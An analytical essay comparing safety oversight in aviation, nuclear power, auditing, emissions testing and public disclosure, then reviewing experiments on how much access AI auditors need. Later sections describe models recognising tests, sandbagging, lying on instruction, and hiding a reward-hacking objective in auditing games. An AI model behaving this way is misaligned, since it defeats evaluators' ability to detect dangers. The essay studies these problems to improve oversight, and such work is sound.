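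In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, in alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA (2026) reported that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and since July 20, 2026 Boeing has again issued them for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes. The FAA (2025) had argued that delegation would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, which may be a better use of their time than the final paperwork. However, the comparison is little evidence about the original failure because, as Airways (2026) notes, these certificates cover individual aircraft, whereas the trouble with MCAS lay in the design.

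### Learning from accidents and near misses

Aviation also relies on investigators who have no part in approving aircraft. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent of the transport department since 1975, investigates crashes and publishes its findings. The FAA does not have to follow the board's recommendations, but the board is free to criticise the FAA. Courts cannot use its reports to decide claims for damages, which lets investigators concentrate on causes rather than blame.

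Crashes are too rare to reveal every hazard, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach chart, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. NASA runs it because pilots might not confide in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

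A near miss also came before the Lion Air crash. On the plane's previous flight, MCAS had pushed the nose down in the same way, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to switch off the system's power. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention switching off the power, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

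AI developers could report near misses too, such as a safeguard that failed in testing or an internal model that tried to get around its restrictions. They would need to agree on what counts as a near miss. A pilot usually knows when two planes have nearly collided, but an engineer who sees a model behave strangely may not know how close it came to causing harm.

### Nuclear power's private inspectors

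After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and told the industry to set and police its own higher standards. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and American plants have had both public and private inspectors ever since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, licenses plants, stations inspectors at them and can fine their owners. INPO has no legal power and keeps its reports private.

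The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. About 20 people, some of them permanent staff and the rest on loan from other utilities, review each nuclear site every two years. They spend two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and a week or two on the report, and INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately tells the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and at the time of the study INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

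INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that publicity would make its reviews less useful. It told GAO, Congress's auditor, that plant staff would speak less openly and utilities would become defensive (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). A utility worried about its reputation might aim only to meet the legal requirements, whereas INPO wants it to exceed them.

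The secrecy has limits. The NRC's inspectors read the reports at the plant, but they may not take copies or base regulatory action on them. An insurer sponsored by the utilities also gets the reports. Plants must tell the NRC about significant safety problems whether or not INPO has found them.

Private scrutiny can displace public scrutiny. GAO found that the NRC had dropped about 12 planned public notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One of these notices would have described relief valves with incorrect settings at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. The NRC was publishing about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly 6% of those it would otherwise have issued. In 1982 it had also cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work, but GAO found no evidence that the NRC still relied on INPO in place of its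 own inspections.

Nobody has shown how much the confidentiality of INPO's reviews increases candour. INPO's account is plausible, but INPO benefits from the secrecy. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) reports that managers at the Millstone and Davis-Besse nuclear plants ignored or retaliated against workers who raised concerns, and that both plants had severe safety problems as a result. INPO reviewed both plants, so confidentiality alone did not ensure that workers could speak freely.

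Davis-Besse also shows that a review of management can miss faults in equipment. In 1984 the NRC inspected the plant's management controls. The next year, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied cooling water to the plant's steam generators. In response, the NRC developed inspections that examined particular safety systems in depth, including the hardware. An AI audit that covered only a developer's policies and committees could similarly miss a fault in the model.

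INPO's method would be hard to copy in AI. Utilities mostly serve different regions, so they can lend each other inspectors without helping a rival, and an accident at one plant damages them all. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector on loan from a rival might learn things worth billions of dollars. The public regulator also matters, and *Changing Business as Usual* treats self-policing as a supplement to government oversight. It cites an American programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The government ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed.

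### Auditing the auditors

In finance, private firms examine a company's confidential records and publish an opinion on its accounts. Brundage and colleagues see this as proof that outsiders can review very sensitive material under professional rules. They compare a system card to a financial statement, which the company writes and an outsider verifies.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. It had been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both contracts if it had audited strictly, and it was sometimes checking work it had helped to design.

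The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and reviews the files of selected audits. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in those audits without naming the clients. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within a year. A similar compromise could suit AI evaluators and developers.

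Companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues write that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about audits that follow procedures closely but may miss larger problems. They also say that audits have a weak record of detecting fraud, and that the public expects more certainty from an audit than auditors promise.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Journalists at the Financial Times had been raising doubts since 2015, and in 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against some of them. The journalists saw a problem that the official checkers missed, even though they had no privileged access, so giving an approved auditor deep access is no reason to shut out everyone else.

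### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software ran the pollution controls fully only during a test. It detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

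Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by attaching portable equipment to a few cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They weren't looking for fraud. Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time. Reading the engine software could have revealed the cheating, and computer scientists later found the relevant code.

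The Volkswagen case is relevant to AI because models can often detect when they are being tested. Evaluators can respond as Volkswagen's investigators did, by making tests more realistic or by examining the system's internals. But a model could learn to behave better under test without anyone at the developer intending it, so even an honest developer could be fooled, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately.

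| | Proactive evaluation | External scrutiny | Transparency | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Trials before sale | The FDA reviews company data and inspects trial sites | Public trial registers and reviews of approved drugs; trade secrets stay confidential | Unfavourable antidepressant trials missing from journals |
| Aviation | Approval of the design, then of each plane | The FAA, with much work delegated to manufacturers; separate accident investigators | Public accident reports; anonymous near-miss reports | Boeing did not tell the FAA about a "catastrophic" simulator test |
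| Nuclear power | Licensing and regular inspection | The NRC and INPO's peer reviewers | Public NRC notices; private INPO reports and grades | Equipment failures at Davis-Besse after a management inspection |
| Finance | Annual audits, mostly of past accounts | Private auditors, inspected by the PCAOB | Public opinions; confidential working papers | Enron and Wirecard |
| Car emissions | Laboratory tests before sale | Regulators and independent researchers | Published limits and test procedures | Volkswagen's software recognised the test |

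### Public or private checkers

Some of these industries rely mainly on government inspectors and others on private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a pattern in nine auditing systems, most of them American. It divides an audit into devising the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees the auditors.

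Public bodies tended to do more where a failure could badly harm third parties, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive or a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues infer that governments should take a direct part in AI tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could handle simpler tests and most audits of governance and security.

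Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of the auditing because, they argue, governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with the technology. The history of the 737 MAX gives some support to this view, since a regulator without enough expertise ends up depending on the company it regulates. But it also gives some support to the view that the regulator should have more expertise.

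Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 people do this kind of auditing at the American aviation regulator and 1,200 at the medical device regulator. They put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024, and an industry of that size would have 600 to 900 auditors if it were staffed at aviation's level. They conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds. The estimate is rough, because the industry has grown since then and the amount of auditing needn't rise in proportion to revenue. Their study can show that risky industries tend to have public inspectors, but not that the inspectors make those industries safer, because it doesn't measure how well the checking works.

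### How far the analogy holds

Some proposals for AI borrow heavily from these industries. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval system for frontier AI based mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. There are several reasons to be more cautious.

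Aviation has an established way of measuring danger. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No one can calculate a similar figure for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. Stein and colleagues scored industries from 1 to 3 on risk, secrecy and similar factors, giving finance 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. For advanced AI, they could give only a range, from 1.7 to 2.86.

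Even a company in an old industry can measure the wrong risks. BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, and neglected the hazards that cause explosions. An AI developer could likewise report fewer offensive or false answers every year while the risk of a catastrophe rose.

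AI also changes much faster than aircraft. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth variation on that design. An AI certificate could not stay valid nearly as long. But the MAX crashed because of a new feature that Boeing had added to an approved design and played down. The speed of AI development is therefore a reason to require new checks when a system changes significantly, and to have someone other than the developer decide which changes are significant.

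The FAA knows what an airliner is for, and the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, even though doctors may prescribe it for others. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and testers cannot try every possible use. Because a model can also do damage before release, *Certified Safe* recommends regulation from early development onwards rather than a single approval.

Another weakness is that writers choose these cases with hindsight. Sulfanilamide and Enron are famous because a disaster led to reform. Far fewer people remember an inspection system that cost a great deal and prevented nothing, or an industry that stayed safe without one. The selection also hides inspection's successes, because a crash that inspectors prevented doesn't become a famous case. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that no two episodes of technological change are entirely parallel.

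The histories also don't show which safeguard was responsible for the improvement. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, reports 20 years of improvement and credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO and a change in the regulator's approach to risk, among other influences. All of these could have helped, and so could better equipment.

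The US Navy's submarines offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2011 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. But SUBSAFE introduced new rules for design, materials, testing, training, record-keeping and audits all at once, so it is hard to tell how much the audits contributed. The Navy also had no shareholders pressing it to launch submarines ahead of a competitor.

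Supporters of early checks reply that AI's novelty strengthens their case, because people who understand a danger poorly have more to learn from testing for it. Bommasani and colleagues add that evidence can come before any harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They also argue that early choices about a technology are hard to reverse. Stein and colleagues offer some historical support from aviation, healthcare and other fields, where public bodies learned from continued access to company information, wrote more standardised guidelines and over time could leave more of the auditing to private firms. On this view, the lack of settled standards in AI is a reason to start examining models closely, because that is how regulators in other industries learned what the standards should be.

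This reply supports early testing, access for outsiders and the collection of near-miss reports more strongly than it supports licensing models on a pass-or-fail test. The first three produce knowledge even when the methods are crude. A simple animal test would have shown in 1937 that the sulfanilamide mixture was poisonous, but no one yet has a conclusive test for many of the dangers people fear from AI. A licence based on a poor test could give false reassurance, as the 737 MAX's certificate did.

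## Field studies of inspectors and public disclosure

Histories of industries rarely show which safeguard worked. A few researchers have found better evidence by changing how inspectors work in some places and not others, or by comparing places where a disclosure rule took effect with places where it didn't. None of them studied AI companies. The most informative experiment concerns factory pollution in India.

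### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. An audit firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories were paying about 24,000 on average for an audit, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

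Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose about half for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
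- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

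The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without telling the auditors that their work might be checked, so the researchers could compare audit reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

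The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. But auditors under the new system still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Those under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

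Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. It did so in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

The result on pollution is less secure than the result on honesty. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also tested the changes together. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers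 did not randomise it separately. Over a period longer than two years, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### More inspections in the same state

A regulator could instead send its own inspectors more often. The same researchers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested this in Gujarat at the same time (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random.

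In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants as the others, and more than twice as likely to cite them for violations. These are the usual administrative measures of success, but the plants improved their compliance only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In a simulation based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator still had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

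Random checks worked on auditors but not on factories. Under the old system, false audit reports were so common that almost any sample would include some, but the heavy penalties were for a small number of extreme polluters, which a random visit would usually miss. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

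Los Angeles County showed restaurant inspection results to customers, whereas the Gujarat audits went to a regulator. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and from January 1998 the county gave every restaurant a grade card at its next inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others let owners choose for some months.

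Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Compulsory display of grade cards raised inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Afterwards, where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

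Scores also rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary. This resembles the unravelling in Milgrom's theory, but Jin and Leslie warn against drawing strong conclusions from the rise because owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

Scores may have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a low score could drive away a restaurant's customers, rather than because kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records, and found that admissions for food-related illness had fallen by 20% relative to the rest of California.

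The illness result became famous. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had since adopted restaurant grading, and found that the result was cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified. They had believed it too, but while designing a randomised trial of grades in Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect.

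So they extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. The longer series showed the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history. It struck the south of the state, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and peaked around 1994. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling when the grade cards were introduced. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not affected. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles.

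Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The model showed an apparent drop in admissions of about a quarter, similar to that in Los Angeles. When they used those counties as the comparison group and allowed food-related and other digestive illnesses to follow separate trends, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero. The margin of error runs from roughly an 18% fall to a 22% rise, so grades may still have prevented some illness.

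Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accept that the difference from the rest of the south is insignificant. They suggest that the benefits of grading may have spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. They add that the drop appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, which makes the outbreak the better explanation.

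Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody in this dispute has overturned them. Customers do seem to respond to hygiene information they see at the right moment. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on the site reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

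### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations to steer patients towards good surgeons and shame bad ones into improving. But surgeons can also lower their death rates by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. On average 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon refuses the 20 sicker patients, the death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%, even if those 20 would have been better off with the operation. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the official formula leaves out.

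The economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for this behaviour in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards. They included heart attack patients who never had surgery, because statistics on operations alone would miss anyone a surgeon had turned away. After publication, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals were also better matched, but overall costs rose and sicker patients fared worse. The economists concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

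Their data covered only elderly patients and the first few years. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998), by contrast, found no sign that New York's reports had reduced elderly patients' access to bypass surgery, and that deaths after the operation had fallen faster there than in the country as a whole. The size of the side effect is therefore uncertain.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

A 1986 American law requires factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law does not limit the releases.

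Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), studied the companies whose share prices fell most when the first emissions figures came out in 1989. These companies later reduced their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Investors had apparently learned something new from the figures, and managers had noticed their reaction.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment. The law covered the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of factories exempt from reporting. The companies also supply the figures, often as estimates. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with government air-monitor readings and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the measurements. Konar and Cohen's result could therefore reflect some changes in accounting as well as cleaner factories.

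### When checking worked

The Gujarat auditors became more honest when the factories no longer chose or paid them, but that change alone might not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. Without spot checks, an auditor with higher pay could take the money and keep filing false reports. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with spot checks. In every existing audit market the researchers knew of, the company under audit hired the auditor directly.

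Inspectors who have no financial conflict still need checking, because some are stricter than others. Seattle and the surrounding King County dealt with this when they introduced restaurant grades in 2017. According to *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, each grade was based on several inspections and on a comparison with other restaurants in the same inspector's area, so that a strict inspector would not put a restaurant at a disadvantage.

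To have an effect, information also had to reach someone who could act on it. Diners could eat elsewhere, and Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity. Where the regulator rarely used its powers, as with plants slightly over the limit, more honest reports made little difference.

Almost every measure could improve even if the thing it was meant to track did not. Inspectors could raise hygiene scores by marking generously, and surgeons could lower their death rates by choosing lower-risk patients. Even in the reformed Gujarat system, plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. An AI developer judged on the share of safety tests its model passes could similarly choose easier tests or train the model on questions like those in the tests.

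### From smokestacks to AI developers

The finding about who pays the auditor applies best to AI, since an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has much the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat auditor. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns and pays evaluators. The gain might be smaller than in Gujarat, because everyone involved there already regarded the audits as unreliable and because some AI evaluators are government bodies or charities with less to lose from an unwelcome finding.

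Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and measuring smoke is a routine skill. Only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons, and they may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for financial audits and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American history shows this is not always enough.

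Spot checks would be easier for AI models than for factories in one respect, because a second team can test exactly the same saved version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But tests for dangerous abilities depend heavily on the tester's skill, so if two teams disagree, one may have tried harder. A bonus for matching the second team's result, like the one in Gujarat, could then penalise an evaluator for finding a danger that the second team missed. Rewarding evaluators for finding faults that others can reproduce would be safer.

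Researchers can't repeat the Gujarat experiment on AI developers, because there are too few to divide into two groups. They could randomise smaller things, such as which evaluator runs a given test or which tests a second team repeats, but they would still struggle to show that the checks prevented serious harm. Los Angeles had about 200 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and economists still mistook the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy. AI catastrophes would be far rarer, so studies of AI oversight will have to rely on intermediate measures such as faults found and fixed.

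## Experiments on how much access an AI audit needs

Researchers can measure how well an AI audit works by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. They can then vary what the auditor is allowed to see and measure how that affects the results. Developers and evaluators often disagree about whether an evaluator should see only a model's answers or also what happens inside it.

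### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that black-box testing can miss rare faults. They also argued that deeper access gives better evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's replies to conservatives and liberals. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal state reveals the user's politics. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't pander.

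Deeper access also speeds up the search for faults. White-box auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. Black-box auditors have to guess, or estimate these effects from many queries. They also can't tell whether a model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it.

Google, by contrast, said when it lobbied the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example.

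Casper and colleagues support their argument mainly by surveying the techniques that each kind of access permits. The survey shows that auditors can do more with more access, but not how much more they will find. It also includes some successes for black-box methods. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using full access to an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed one.

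### A probe in place of an auditor

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what access adds. (Sarah Cen also co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit.) They varied access together with two other resources, data and computing power. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that they train to carry out one kind of audit. The method has five steps:

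1. Choose an audit question to which the researchers know the answers, and a way to score the probe.
2. Give the probe examples of what an auditor would see, each with the right answer attached, so that it learns to predict the answer.
3. Test the probe on examples it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this for every combination of access, data and computing power, 64 times each, to allow for chance.
5. Draw curves through the combinations that give the same score, like the contour lines on a map.

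The curves show whether an auditor could use more of one resource to make up for having less of another. A resource doesn't help if adding it never moves the probe to a better curve.

At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's answer. The next level adds a measure of the model's confidence, such as the probability it gave to each word. Further levels add the neural network's hidden layers, which lie between its input and output and process information in sequence. These are added one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Data means the number of queries or transcripts the probe gets, and computing power means the size of the probe.

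### Measuring a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe estimates how differently a model treats two groups. For example, if a model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and made some fairer than others. For each classifier, the probe estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 decisions.

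Extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on how many decisions the probe was given. More decisions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes.

Data matters so much here because small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose a model approves about half of each group, and an auditor estimates the gap by subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's. With two decisions from each group, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.5. With 50 from each group, it will be off by about 0.1. An auditor who also sees the model's internal workings for the four people in the smaller sample still learns little about how it treats everyone else.

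Computing power helped partly because of how the experiment was designed. The probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap that a person could calculate on paper by subtraction.

### Catching a swapped answer

In the second task, the probe has to detect when a dishonest developer swaps one model response for another. For example, an auditor might ask how a loan model would treat a particular applicant, and the developer might secretly report the model's response to a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and gave the probe up to 1,400 queries per classifier.

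The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The probe scored about 0.5 when it had access only to the final decision, however much data or computing power it had, because a "yes" or "no" alone doesn't reveal which applicant it belongs to. The model's confidence added 0.08 to the score on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps details about the applicant that later layers lose. An auditor who stopped asking for access after the middle layer would have missed that gain.

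Even with access to every layer, the probe did little better than guessing when it had only one query per classifier. Beyond about 100 queries, more data made little difference.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer swapped in an applicant about whom the model was equally confident. When Goyal and colleagues dropped this precaution, the probe could detect the swap almost perfectly from the model's confidence alone.

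### Catching a lie

The third task used four openly available language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). Each model answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive the user. Llama, for example, correctly called Bishkek a city when told to be truthful, and called it a type of Kyrgyz cuisine when told to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

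Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and that one layer, the probe scored 0.98, so more layers could add little. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

The benefit of the first hidden layer may be exaggerated, because the probe received only a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order. It also had no general knowledge, whereas a human auditor could look up a name like Bishkek. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

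### Trading transcripts for access

For the Mistral model, ten times as much data makes up for losing access to the hidden layer nearest the output. The largest probe scores 0.849 with that layer and 100 transcripts. If the developer reveals no hidden layers, the probe scores 0.856 with the word probabilities and 1,000 transcripts.

The same trade is worse or impossible for the other models:

| Model | Score with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | Score with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers | Transcripts needed to replace the layer |
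|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 | About 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 | More than 3,000 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 | More than 3,000 |

An auditor who calculated the trade-off on Mistral and applied it to Qwen would have given up much more than they gained. Transcripts also require more work than they seem to, because the probe can be trained on them only if someone has already identified which replies are lies.

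### Unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

In one of these tests, a user who claimed to want a weapon asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous science. The model's answer counted as a lie if it differed from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, while Qwen's scored about 0.74. Llama's probe did worse with more access, scoring 0.57 with word probabilities and no hidden layers but 0.49 with all the layers.

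A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect when a model was following an instruction to deceive. A model that lies for another reason may have different internal patterns, and a probe with access to more of the model's internals can fit more narrowly to the lies it was trained on.

This is a serious weakness for safety audits, because a model could pass a test for dangerous abilities by withholding correct answers to dangerous questions, which researchers call sandbagging.

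### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to ordinary queries failed.

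The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence. Only one team had the lowest level of access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The game also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

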